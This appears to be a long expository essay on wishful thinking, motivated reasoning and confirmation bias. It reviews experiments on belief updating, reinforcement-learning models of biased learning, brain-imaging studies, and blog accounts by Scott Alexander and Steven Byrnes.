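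Higher bonuses had a better chance of reducing wishful thinking in the dot task, because participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no statistically significant wishful thinking. Those who never counted were right 73% of the time, and a higher bonus did not reduce their bias. Among the 154 people who sometimes counted, it did. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that pay reduces wishful thinking by leading people to get better evidence, not by making them resist the wish itself. This is plausible but has weaker support than the main result, because people chose whether to count and the bonus had only a marginally significant effect across all the counters.

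In their revised model, people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit but not beyond it, and the limit depends on how clear the evidence is. Zimmermann's result fits this reasonably well, since someone who makes an effort can search her memory again but cannot look again at a patch that appeared for 150 milliseconds.

A fifth experiment, with 600 participants, compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a particular pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the favourable pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. Those facing losses were about 14 points less accurate on the unwelcome pattern, but those hoping for gains were about 5 points more accurate on it. Some of the second group may have been hedging, since answering "no gain" would at least earn them the accuracy bonus if they were right.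 The reversal was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as fond of risk.

Both groups had the same reason to want the money, so wanting an outcome was not enough to produce wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues think anxiety makes the difference, and suggest that earlier laboratory studies gave mixed results because nearly all of them used gains. Participants also differed a good deal. Their bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half, and some consistently expected the worst.

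### Messages that reveal nothing about their source

Judgements about tilted patches are very different from political ones, and an experimenter cannot assign people their political wishes. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, instead removed the influence of the prior. He asked people for the median of their beliefs about some quantity, meaning the figure they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than this figure, and had to judge whether the source of the message was truthful.

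If the source either always tells the truth or always lies, its message should not change a Bayesian's trust in it. A truthful source will say "higher" if the answer is above her median, and a lying source will say "higher" if the answer is below it. She thinks each has probability 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The same holds for "lower", whether or not her median is sensible and however much it differs from anyone else's.

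Thaler's participants nonetheless trusted a source more when its message was politically welcome. He found evidence of this on seven subjects, including gun laws, climate change, crime and immigration. Students in the death penalty experiment had a legitimate reason to distrust an unwelcome study, but Thaler's participants had no such reason if the medians they gave were accurate.

Suppose someone believes that crime has risen a lot but gives a cautious estimate, and really thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is higher. She should then give a source that says "higher" a 60% chance of being truthful, even if she has no wish in the matter. Such reporting errors could explain the whole pattern only if they leaned in the politically welcome direction on many different topics. This is possible, particularly if people hold back their more partisan beliefs when first asked, but motivated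 reasoning seems the simpler explanation.

### Two disputed findings

In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported that people revise their beliefs about their own futures optimistically. They asked participants to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them how often each happens to people in general, and asked again. Participants changed their estimates more when the general figure was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

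Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this pattern is a statistical artefact, partly because the original method can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a non-smoker believes that 30% of people get a certain lung disease and that her own risk is a third of the average, or 10%. She then learns that the average is only 20%. The original method counts this as bad news because 20% is higher than her estimate for herself. But the news is good, because the average is lower than she believed. If she still thinks her risk is a third of the average, she should lower her estimate to about 7%, and the researchers would then record her as having resisted bad news. Shah and colleagues used simulations to show that even unbiased agents could appear optimistic under such methods, and they found no evidence of optimistic updating in their own experiments.

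The criticism applies less to Möbius and colleagues, who knew how informative their feedback was, so they could calculate the correct response. Engelmann and colleagues add that the 2011 study did not vary the wish experimentally. People may discount bad news about their futures, but the original result is not good evidence that they do.

The other dispute is about whether skill with numbers protects people from motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that it can make such reasoning worse. They showed people a table of results that was easy to misread, and told some that it was about a skin cream and others that it was about gun control. Suppose, for example, that 200 of the 280 people who used a cream improved, as did 90 of the 110 who did not use it. The cream may look successful because 200 is the largest number in the table, but only 71% of its users improved, against 82%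 of the others. Kahan and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version, but that on gun control they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. They called this motivated numeracy, and suggested that skilled people were using their skill selectively.

The task improves on the death penalty experiment by having a correct answer. Participants had to say what the table showed, not whether gun control works, so their prior beliefs about gun control did not justify misreading it. But those beliefs might still have affected how carefully they checked. People have reason to recheck an answer they consider absurd, whether or not they dislike it, and skilled people gain more from rechecking.

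A 2021 replication by Emil Persson and colleagues, with methods and analysis registered in advance, did not clearly confirm that the political bias grows with numerical skill. People may misread politically unwelcome tables, but the claim that numerical skill makes them more likely to do so remains doubtful.

### Can a wishful thinker be a Bayesian?

These experiments mostly treat a departure from Bayes' rule as a sign that a wish has influenced a belief. David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger challenged this assumption in 2024. They argued that two groups with the same prior and evidence but opposite goals could reach opposite conclusions by fully Bayesian calculations. Adopting a goal gives people feelings they would not otherwise have, and they can treat these feelings as additional evidence.

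This may describe what happens well, but it does not restore the separation between goals and beliefs. A feeling is evidence for a claim only to the extent that a person is more likely to have it if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a woman decides to back one side in a dispute and then feels confident that it is right. If she would have felt the same whether or not it was right, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her feeling is not evidence either way. If she treats the ratio as 2, she will raise her probability that her side is right from 50% to 67%. Her arithmetic will be correct, but she would have reached a different probability if she had chosen the other side. Keeping goals and beliefs apart therefore requires both following Bayes' rule and preventing goals from influencing the likelihoods used in it.

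Rigoli puts the influence of goals at a later stage. In his model, the mind first applies Bayes' rule, without the person being aware of it, to get the posterior P(H | O) of each hypothesis H after an observation O. It then calculates the expected value of accepting each hypothesis:

V(A) = Σ V(A, H) × P(H | O).

Here A is a hypothesis the person might accept, and the sum runs over the hypotheses H that might be true. V(A, H) is the value of accepting A when H is true, which can include the approval of friends as well as practical benefits. The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value, and her confidence is the difference between its expected value and the runner-up's.

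In Rigoli's example, a person unconsciously gives climate change a 0.2 probability of being real. Accepting it is worth 10 to her if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so the expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting the opposite view is worth only 2, she will consciously believe in climate change, with a confidence of 1.6. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward would be infinite if God exists. Pascal meant the wager as advice, but Rigoli suggests that people already form many beliefs this way without knowing it.

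The payoffs do not change the posterior, so the model keeps goals and beliefs apart in its first stage and mixes them in its second. It is as though the caretaker were aware only of the alarm and not of his own sound estimate of 0.05.

Surprisingly, wanting something to be true has no effect on belief in this model. Suppose a person would be happier by an amount b if climate change were a hoax. If it were, she would get b whatever she believed, so b adds b × P(hoax | O) to the value of both beliefs and cancels out when they are compared. Only payoffs that depend on what she believes can change her belief. Rigoli considers this a strength, because reviews have found mixed evidence for optimism and better evidence that people raise their estimates of a danger when overlooking it would be harmful. But the reviews he cites on optimism date from 1995 to 2009, long before the experiments on shocks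 and losses.

The evidence for the second point can also be read another way. In one study, people estimated the chance that a child would eat a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the child's father might put up a fence after hearing their judgement than when he could do nothing. Rigoli takes this to mean that the consequences of a mistake had influenced their beliefs. But people who knew the father was listening had a reason to exaggerate, and may have given high estimates to get the fence built. If so, they were acting like the caretaker who sounds the alarm at a probability of 0.05.

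The model could explain the results of Engelmann and colleagues if believing oneself safe brings relief, since relief depends on what a person accepts. Let p be the posterior probability that the pattern was safe, M the prize for a correct answer and r the relief. Accepting that it was safe is worth pM + r, and accepting that it was threatening is worth (1 − p)M. The person will believe that she is safe whenever

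p > ½ − r/(2M).

If r is 1 and M is 2, she will believe it at any probability above 0.25. Raising M to 20 should move the threshold to 0.475 and remove nearly all the bias. Yet Engelmann and colleagues raised the prize by a factor of up to 200, and the bias shrank only where extra effort could help participants see better. Rigoli allows for the value of money to level off as amounts grow, which would weaken the prediction, but raising the prize from £0.10 to £8 should still have some effect.

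Rigoli also uses the model to explain the "backfire effect", in which people who hear an argument against their view become more confident of it. For example, a man who hates agreeing with an acquaintance will be reluctant to accept whatever she says. Theories that leave out motivation could also explain this reaction, although Rigoli doubts it. If the man thinks she is wrong more often than chance, her support for a claim is evidence against it. Studies of the effect have produced mixed findings, and some researchers doubt that it exists.

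### Which findings hold up

The best evidence that a wish can change what people take evidence to show comes from the experiments on shocks and losses, because Engelmann and colleagues assigned the wish and found the effect in several tasks. These experiments tested quick judgements about unclear patterns, and Engelmann and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect to other settings. Thaler's experiment is the best evidence of the effect in politics. The finding that people respond unevenly to feedback about their ability is also credible, although later results have varied, and Zimmermann's work suggests that some of the distortion happens in memory.

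The uneven scrutiny that Lord, Ross and Lepper observed is real, but strong prior beliefs could explain it. The evidence is much weaker for optimistic updating about life events and for the claim that numerical skill increases political bias. Wishes may still have had an influence in these studies, since a person can have both a strong prior belief and a strong wish.

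## Confirmation bias where nothing is wished for

People can show confirmation bias even when they don't wish for a particular answer, because of how they choose tests or how they learn from results they had no part in choosing.

### Testing a guess

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave the 2-4-6 problem to 29 psychology students. He told them whether each set of three numbers they proposed fitted his rule, and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

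Six students got the rule right at the first attempt, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced anything. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. A student who thinks this might try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit the real rule, so he hears "yes" each time and never learns that 1, 2, 50 would also fit. The successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the others tried fewer than four. Many more of the successful students' sets also conflicted with the ideas they had been considering. Even after students heard that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried fitted that same rule slightly more than half the time.

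The sequence 6, 8, 10 is certain to get a "yes" whether the rule is "up in twos" or "increasing". The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1, and the answer gives the student no new reason to prefer "up in twos" to the broader rule. It does rule out some other ideas, such as one student's suggestion that the numbers add up to twelve.

Wason thought the students were seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that the students were using a "positive test strategy", examining cases where they expected to find the property of interest. This is different from avoiding refutation, because a case expected to have the property may lack it. How the hypothesis overlaps with the truth determines whether testing cases expected to have the property is more likely to expose a mistake than testing cases expected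 to lack it.

Let t be the proportion of all cases that have the property and h the proportion that the hypothesis picks out. Let z⁺ be the chance that a case it picks out lacks the property, and z⁻ the chance that a case it leaves out has it. Then

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ × (1 − h)/h.

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that h equals t, this becomes

z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t)/t.

A positive test is then more likely to refute the hypothesis whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people, of whom 50 are ill. If she examines someone she expects to be ill, she has a 50% chance of finding a mistake. The other 50 ill people are among the remaining 9,900, so if she examines someone she expects to be healthy, her chance of finding a mistake is only about 1 in 200.

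The strategy fails when everything that fits the hypothesis also fits a broader true rule, because z⁺ is then zero. About one in six sets of three numbers is in increasing order, so the students' target was fairly rare, but "up in twos" covers only a tiny part of it. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television advertising sells his products, when any visual advertising would do. Every television commercial he tries will work, so trying more of them won't show him his mistake.

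Positive tests can also fail because the question is poor. In experiments by Mark Snyder and William Swann, people checking whether someone was an extravert often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. An introvert can answer that too, so the answer reveals little. In other cases the negative test is impractical. A university can see how the students it admitted are doing, but to find out whether it was wrong about the applicants it rejected, it would have to admit some of them.

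One variation on the 2-4-6 task suggests that people were not protecting their first guess. Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that every set was either "DAX" or "MED". Participants had to discover that increasing sets were DAX and all others were MED. They made even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules, so a positive test of one was also a negative test of the other. Like Enke's on-screen reminder, the labels helped by drawing attention to something people had overlooked.

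Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) recommends treating confirmation bias as a normal form of reasoning and then asking when it fails. This approach works well for positive testing. It is harder to defend as normal reasoning when people see all the evidence and still learn more from the part that agrees with them.

### Learning more from agreement

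Psychologists study this with a simple model from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards which actions are worth taking. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of what each option pays. After seeing a result R, it updates the estimate by

Q ← Q + αδ, where δ = R − Q.

The prediction error, δ, is the difference between the result and the estimate. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. An unbiased learner uses the same α for every result. A learner with confirmation bias uses a larger α when the result supports the choice it has just made, as in this example:

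| | Better than expected | Worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Option it chose | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Option it rejected | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose there are two options, each of which pays 1 half the time and otherwise nothing, and the learner sees both results every time. If its estimate for the chosen option is 0.5, a payment raises the estimate to 0.65, but a failure to pay lowers it only to 0.45. The estimate stops drifting upwards when the average rise equals the average fall:

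½ × 0.3 × (1 − Q) = ½ × 0.1 × Q,

which gives Q = 0.75. For the rejected option the two rates change places, and Q settles near 0.25. Individual results will keep pushing the estimates above and below these levels. A learner that picked an option at random and stayed with it would come to think it three times as good as an identical alternative.

Further evidence will not correct the mistake. In general, these rates lead the learner to multiply the true odds of a payment by 3 for the option it chooses and divide them by 3 for the one it rejects. If it has settled on an option that pays 40% of the time, it will value that option at about 0.67 and an alternative that pays 60% of the time at about 0.33. It may still switch after a run of unusual results, but on average it values the worse option twice as highly as the better one. Nothing in the rule represents a wish for either option to be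 better.

Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, found this pattern in people's choices. Two groups of 20 people repeatedly chose one symbol from a pair, each of which could win or lose them a point. The first group saw only the result for the symbol they had chosen, and they learned more from good results than from bad ones, which optimism alone could explain. The second group also saw the result for the other symbol, and they learned more from its bad results than from its good ones. An optimist should have done the opposite. A model with one learning rate for confirming results and another for disconfirming ones fit people's choices better than a model that distinguished only good results from bad.

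In some pairs, the better symbol became the worse one halfway through. After the switch, people with a stronger bias chose correctly less often. When two symbols were equally good, these people also developed a stronger preference for one of them.

Researchers estimate these learning rates from people's choices, and a habit of repeating one's last choice could produce similar behaviour. Palminteri and colleagues tested a model with such a habit and found that it fitted less well, though they had only 20 people in each group. Later work has strengthened the case for uneven learning. *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) cites two experiments from 2020 that found the same reversal for rejected options. A review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, concludes that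 uneven learning of this general kind appears in many settings and in several species.

The participants in these experiments may not have been free of wishes, since they wanted points and, having chosen a symbol, may have wanted to have chosen well. Palminteri and colleagues suggest that the bias might help to protect self-esteem. Unpleasant outcomes would give a clearer test. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain, vicarious pain, and cognitive effort* gives the prediction for people who see a cue that suggests severe pain. If they have confirmation bias, they should learn more when the pain is worse than they expected than when it is milder. Someone who was hoping for mild pain should learn more when it is milder than expected.

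### How a decision changes the weight of later evidence

Some experiments use questions whose answers nobody is likely to care about. In *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (2018), Talluri, Urai and colleagues showed ten people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. The participants then saw a second cloud, whose direction did not depend on the first, and estimated the average direction of the two. The second cloud influenced their estimates more when it agreed with the answer they had just given.

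The same thing happened with numbers. In an earlier experiment that Talluri and colleagues reanalysed, 21 people saw eight numbers and said whether the average was above or below 50. They then saw eight more and estimated the average of all sixteen. Suppose the first eight average 54, so the person says "above". If the next eight average 60, the right answer is 57, and if they average 40, it is 47. Now suppose she weights the second set's distance from 50 by 0.6 when that set agrees with her answer and by 0.4 when it doesn't, instead of by 0.5 each time. Her estimates will be 58 and 48, both too high.

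Two other explanations account for this result less well. A person might see everything as slightly more clockwise on some trials than on others, which would affect both answers, but this fitted the data worse for nine of the ten people in the dot task. The first answer might instead shift the final estimate by a fixed amount. This may have happened with some participants as well, but it can't explain why they distinguished better between second clouds that agreed with their first answer than between clouds that didn't. The bias also depended more on the answer people gave than on how the first cloud had really moved. Talluri and colleagues conclude that making a decision directs attention towards evidence that agrees with it.

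A 2025 follow-up, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, looked for the bias in recordings of brain activity. It reports no sign that making a decision caused the brain's sensory areas to represent conflicting evidence less precisely. The difference was in how much of that information people used in their later judgement, and the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, seemed to be involved. If this is right, people underuse conflicting evidence that their brains have registered accurately.

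The bias can be larger when people control what they look at. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants who could choose what to inspect before reconsidering a decision spent more time on the option they had already picked, especially if they were confident. This made them more likely to stick with wrong answers. The effect disappeared when the experimenters chose what participants saw. Talluri's participants showed a bias even though they had no control over the second cloud, so control seems to matter in some tasks but not to be necessary in all.

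### When the bias improves choices

A learner that values two identical options at 0.75 and 0.25 is clearly mistaken, but Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the same bias can earn it more if its choices are noisy. A noisy learner sometimes picks the option it thinks is worse, and does so more often when its two estimates are close. The usual formula for the probability that it picks option 1 is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(Q₁ − Q₂)/β)),

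where β, the temperature, measures the amount of noise.

Suppose the options pay 60% and 40% of the time and β is 0.2. A learner with accurate estimates will pick the better option 73% of the time. Learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 would move the estimates to roughly 0.8 and 0.2. Both estimates would be wrong, but the learner would pick the better option 95% of the time. The bias helps because a learner that sees both results usually comes to favour the better option, and the bias then raises its estimate of that option and lowers its estimate of the other.

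Lefebvre and colleagues simulated a biased learner and one that kept an accurate running average. Over 1,024 choices, the biased learner earned 1.6% more when the noise β was 0.1, 4.6% more when it was 0.2 and 5.5% more when it was 0.3. These figures use the best pair of learning rates for each amount of noise, so a person with a different degree of bias might gain less or even lose. Without noise, the accurate learner did better by about 0.2%. The biased learner's advantage also disappeared in very short sequences and when choices were almost random. If the learner sees only the result of its own choice, optimism helps at some reward rates and pessimism at others.

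The simulated learners still benefited from confirmation bias when the better and worse options switched partway through, as long as their choices were noisy. The bias can hurt a learner for a while after a switch and still help over the whole task, so this result is compatible with the poor performance of Palminteri's more biased participants after such a change. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* extends the argument from individuals to groups.

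This reasoning supports distorting the estimates only if the learner cannot make its choices less noisy. If it could cut β to a third, accurate estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 would lead to the same choices as 0.8 and 0.2. Like the caretaker's inflated fear of fire, the distorted estimates also cause trouble in other decisions. If someone offers the learner a guaranteed 0.7 in place of its next turn, it should accept, because even the better option is worth only 0.6. With an estimate of 0.8, it will probably refuse.

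### Beliefs that settle together

Most conclusions rest on several pieces of evidence, and people may interpret each piece in light of the others. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, call this "coherence-based reasoning". They describe a reasoning task as a network of nodes, each standing for a claim such as "the witness is reliable" or "the suspect is guilty". A node's activation represents how strongly the person believes the claim. Positive links connect claims that fit together, and negative links connect claims that conflict. Activation spreads along the links until the network settles, with high activation for the leading conclusion and the evidence for it, and low activation for everything opposed to them.

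Influence runs both ways along the links, so evidence strengthens a conclusion, and the stronger conclusion changes how the person sees the evidence. Suppose a detective begins by thinking a suspect equally likely to be guilty or innocent. A witness identifies the suspect, which is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. A smudged fingerprint, judged on its own, is 1.5 times as likely if he is guilty. If the two are independent, the odds of guilt are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. But the detective now half expects a match, and the smudge starts to look like a clear print. If he gives it a likelihood ratio of 4 as well, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%.

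The detective can reasonably think the print more likely to be the suspect's once he has heard the witness. His mistake is to then treat his increased confidence in the print as independent evidence, which counts the witness twice, much as students in the death penalty experiment may have counted their priors twice. Simon and Read say such reasoning violates a "norm of directionality", which requires people to reason from evidence to conclusions and not back again.

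The detective doesn't have to want the suspect to be guilty. But nodes in the network can also represent preferences and emotions, so if he dislikes the suspect, his dislike can strengthen the case just as the witness did. On this account, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are one process, and goals and beliefs influence each other directly. Simon and Read think the process usually serves people well, because it lets them reach a usable conclusion from conflicting evidence. It goes wrong when some nodes or links are mistaken or too strong.

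The framework covers many biases, including hindsight bias and the halo effect (the tendency to let one good quality improve one's opinion of a person's other qualities). That breadth is also a weakness, because a network with adjustable links could fit almost any bias after the fact. Simon and Read take the published findings of bias as sound, although some have proved doubtful. They also leave aside most questions about how people come by their evidence, so they do not explain positive testing. The dot experiment only partly supports their account. Talluri and colleagues found that people gave extra weight to agreeing evidence that came after their decision, but found no such difference for evidence that came before it. If a conclusion reshapes all the evidence, it should have affected the earlier evidence too. However, judging the direction of some dots is much simpler than judging a suspect,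 and two-way influence may be stronger when there are more beliefs to reconcile.

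## Why the brain lets goals reach beliefs

In Simon and Read's network, preferences and beliefs influence each other directly. The human brain seems to keep them more separate. It appears to learn what will happen partly separately from what will be rewarding, so we need to explain why wishes affect beliefs at all. Some writers treat the influence as a by-product of using goals to direct attention and thought. Others think it is useful, for example because people who believe their own claims find it easier to persuade others. Both could be right, since the first idea mainly explains how wishes reach beliefs and the second explains why evolution might have allowed it. Much of what follows is speculative.

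### Separate signals for events and rewards

The learners in the symbol-choosing experiments updated their estimates with an error about reward, the reward prediction error. A world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, can learn from a different error. Suppose a woman thinks that pressing a button will bring up a certain picture with probability T. If the picture appears, her state prediction error is 1 − T, and she updates by

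T ← T + η(1 − T),

where η is the learning rate. If T is 0.3 and η is 0.2, her estimate rises to 0.44, and she scales down her estimates for the other pictures to match. The rule doesn't mention reward. She would learn the same thing whether the picture was worth 25 cents or nothing.

In *States versus Rewards* (2010), Gläscher, Daw and colleagues looked for both errors in the brains of 18 people. On each trial, participants pressed two buttons in turn to move through a branching series of abstract pictures, and chance partly decided which picture came next. In the first session, they could not win money, and the computer showed them which buttons to press. They then learned that the three final pictures would pay 0, 10 or 25 cents, and in the second session they chose for themselves.

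On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 participants picked the better button, although someone who learned only from rewards would have had no reason to prefer it. Guessing would produce a result this good about one time in twenty. Their later choices are better evidence that they had learned how the pictures were connected. A model trained on the first session's events in their true order explained those choices better than 99.6% of models trained on shuffled orders.

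In brain scans, activity in the intraparietal sulcus, towards the back of the brain, and in the lateral prefrontal cortex rose with the state prediction error. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, rose with the reward prediction error. Gläscher and colleagues found no such link between the ventral striatum and the state error. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reports a similar division in 28 people, though with state errors in the insula and prefrontal cortex.

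The division is not complete. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, expected the ventral striatum to reflect only values learned by trial and error. It also reflected predictions from a model of the task, in about the same proportion as people's choices did. This is compatible with keeping goals and beliefs apart, because what a person expects to gain should depend on what she thinks will happen. Findings about dopamine fit that separation a little less well. Scientists have long linked dopamine neurons to the reward error, but according to *Multiple associative structures created by reinforcement and incidental statistical learning mechanisms*, these neurons also signal when an outcome differs from the expected one in kind, not just in value. A review, *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, likewise concludes that dopamine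 errors can reflect which specific outcome a cue predicts.

If the brain uses the same chemical to help it learn both what happened and how good it was, rewards might bias what it learns about events. None of these studies shows that this happens. But even separate learning signals would not guarantee unbiased beliefs, since a person could learn accurately from everything she saw and still choose what to look at according to her wishes.

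### Do people see what they want to see?

A 2019 brain-imaging experiment tested whether a reward could affect perception. Thirty people looked at blends of a face and a scene, and earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. Before each picture, a teammate or an opponent bet 40 cents on whether the face or the scene would be stronger. Participants won 40 cents if a teammate was right and lost 40 cents if a teammate was wrong, and the reverse held for an opponent. The outcome of the bet depended only on the actual picture, so participants could earn the most by ignoring the bet when they answered.

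Participants nonetheless leaned towards the answer they wanted. They reported more scenes when a teammate bet on a scene and fewer when an opponent did, so the mere mention of the word "scene" cannot explain the result. Participants with a stronger bias earned less. The same pattern appeared in another 28 people tested outside the scanner.

The researchers then asked whether people had seen the pictures differently or only answered differently. They used a drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. If the starting point is closer to "face", a person needs less evidence to say "face", which the researchers interpreted as a bias in responding. They interpreted faster accumulation of evidence for "face" from the same picture as a bias in perception. A model with both biases fitted best. Brain activity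 typical of the category people wanted to see also increased. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* reviews this and related evidence for the view that motivation biases perception and action through different brain systems.

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, dispute this. They point out that faster accumulation can also come from a response bias that grows while a person is deciding. In their main test, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. Eye movements normally follow perceived speed closely, so they can be used to measure perception without asking about it. When one answer paid more, people gave that answer more often, but their eyes did not follow the higher-paying dot any faster.

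That result damages the 2019 experiment less than it seems to, because the payments worked differently. Wolf and colleagues paid 10 cents for correctly naming one dot as faster and 1 cent for correctly naming the other, so a person should have given the better-paid answer whenever its probability was above 1/11. Participants who leaned towards that answer could have been acting like the caretaker who sounds the alarm for an unlikely fire. The payments gave them a reason to choose it, but not to hope it was true.

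Their other experiments suggest that goals may change what people see by changing where they look. When 60 people searched for digits hidden in visual noise, they looked slightly closer to the place where the valuable digits usually appeared, and once Wolf and colleagues allowed for this, there was no sign that people saw better there. With blends of a face and a house, a picture that was 43% face seemed evenly balanced when people were made to look between the eyes, compared with 49% when they looked at part of the house. When asked to try to see one image rather than the other, people moved their eyes to different places without being told to. Participants in the 2019 experiment may have done the same, though nobody has shown that they did.

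Wolf and colleagues conclude that motivation affects where people look and what they say but not how the brain interprets its input. Those two effects probably don't fully explain how motivation changes belief. Participants in Engelmann and colleagues' study saw some patches for only 150 milliseconds, which left almost no time to look elsewhere, and their privately reported confidence still shifted. But a wish can distort a belief without changing perception, by affecting how a person later judges what she saw. Goal-belief separation fails in that case too, and it can also fail when she looks where it suits her and forgets that she chose to look there.

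### Learning not to look

The blogger Scott Alexander begins *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* by explaining why a brain might need separate learning systems. If someone travels to a place full of lions and gets mauled, ordinary reinforcement learning should make the part of her brain that proposed the trip less likely to propose it again. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant, so if the part that recognises lions learned in the same way, it would learn to stop recognising them, and a lion would eat her. Alexander infers that pleasure and pain train the systems that choose actions, but not the ones that perceive.

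Some actions, however, serve only to gather information. A person who notices a yellowish blob at the edge of her vision has to turn her head to find out what it is, and it might be something bad. Most people would turn, but many who suspect they are behind on their taxes avoid opening the program where they could check. Checking is an action, so reinforcement can discourage it, even though it can't make them see the wrong figure on the screen.

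Timing probably matters here, because ignoring a lion has consequences much sooner than ignoring a tax bill does. Suppose checking has an 80% chance of revealing bad news, which would cause 10 units of distress now but let the person avoid 30 units of penalties next year. The expected value of checking is 0.8 × (30 − 10) = 16. A learner that credits an action only with what follows within the hour would value checking at −8 and learn to avoid it.

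Alexander extends the idea to beliefs, explicitly as speculation. Taxes and politics are so new evolutionarily that the brain may handle them partly with systems that reinforcement can train and partly with systems it can't. If reinforcement had full control, people could train themselves to believe their taxes were done, no matter what letters arrived. Even 5% of the control could be enough to train them not to check. Reinforcement might also affect less visible steps, such as how much weight they give an unwelcome fact or whether they make an excuse for it.

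In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander discusses an objection several readers made to the lion argument. A reinforcement learner tries to maximise its total reward over time. Seeing the lion is unpleasant, but being eaten is much worse, so a good learner would learn to see it. Alexander replies by imagining that he owns Bitcoin and looks every day at an arrow that shows whether the price has risen. He never sells, so no later event rewards him for reading the arrow correctly. A green arrow makes him feel good and a red one makes him feel bad, yet he never starts to see red arrows as green.

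The example shows that people can see well without a separate reward for every correct perception. As Alexander accepts, reward could still play some part in training vision. The visual system might learn general rules from many experiences, and a change that made red arrows look green might damage the rest of vision. One commenter suggested that some visual areas have their own reward signal, which responds to frightening and exciting sights alike because both are worth noticing. Gläscher and colleagues found results that fit the broad division between learning about events and learning about rewards, but they didn't test whether unpleasant sights train people to look away.

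Alexander also describes a lapse of his own. While on a diet, he walked through a friend's kitchen and looked for brownies at the edge of the counter, carefully avoiding the part where they were most likely to be. The caretaker who sniffs only in the rooms farthest from the boiler does much the same.

### Wants that choose the training data

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, starts from a similar point but gives a more detailed account. He thinks the brain's world model learns by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors. If someone opens her wallet hoping it's full of cash and sees that it isn't, her world model will update whether she likes it or not. Decisions depend on a different signal that Byrnes calls valence, which is the brain's running estimate of how good or bad the present thought is. The brain tends to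 keep and build on thoughts with positive valence and discard those with negative valence.

Goals can influence beliefs indirectly, because decisions determine what the world model learns from. A man who would like to believe that socialists are violent can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the first fifty, and avoid thinking about how he found them. His world model will then learn from those stories in the usual way.

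The bias enters at the last step, if he doesn't allow for how he chose the stories. Suppose violence features in 1% of all stories about socialists, and the man reads fifty ordinary stories as well as his fifty violent ones. A system that learned only to predict the next story he read would come to expect violence about half the time, which would fit his reading but greatly overstate how violent socialists are. To correct this, his world model would also have to represent how he had searched, a step many of Enke's participants missed. If Byrnes is right about how the brain learns, selection neglect may be the default, and correcting for it may take extra thought.

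Valence also directs what people think about when no new evidence is arriving. Byrnes gives the example of a person trying to open a coconut. She keeps the end of the plan in mind ("and then the coconut will be open") and searches for a beginning that would plausibly lead to it. The appeal of this ending carries over to each thought along the way, so she keeps searching.

Now suppose she has designed a device and tries to work out how it might fail, which is known as red-teaming. She has to keep in mind the unpleasant ending "and then the device fails". In Byrnes's model, the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. If the effort of thinking counts for −1 and this ending for −5, each step is worth −6, and she stops at the first excuse. With an attractive ending worth +5, each step would be worth +4, and she would continue. Byrnes suggests that this is why organisations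 often give red-teaming to a separate team, whose members want to find a fault.

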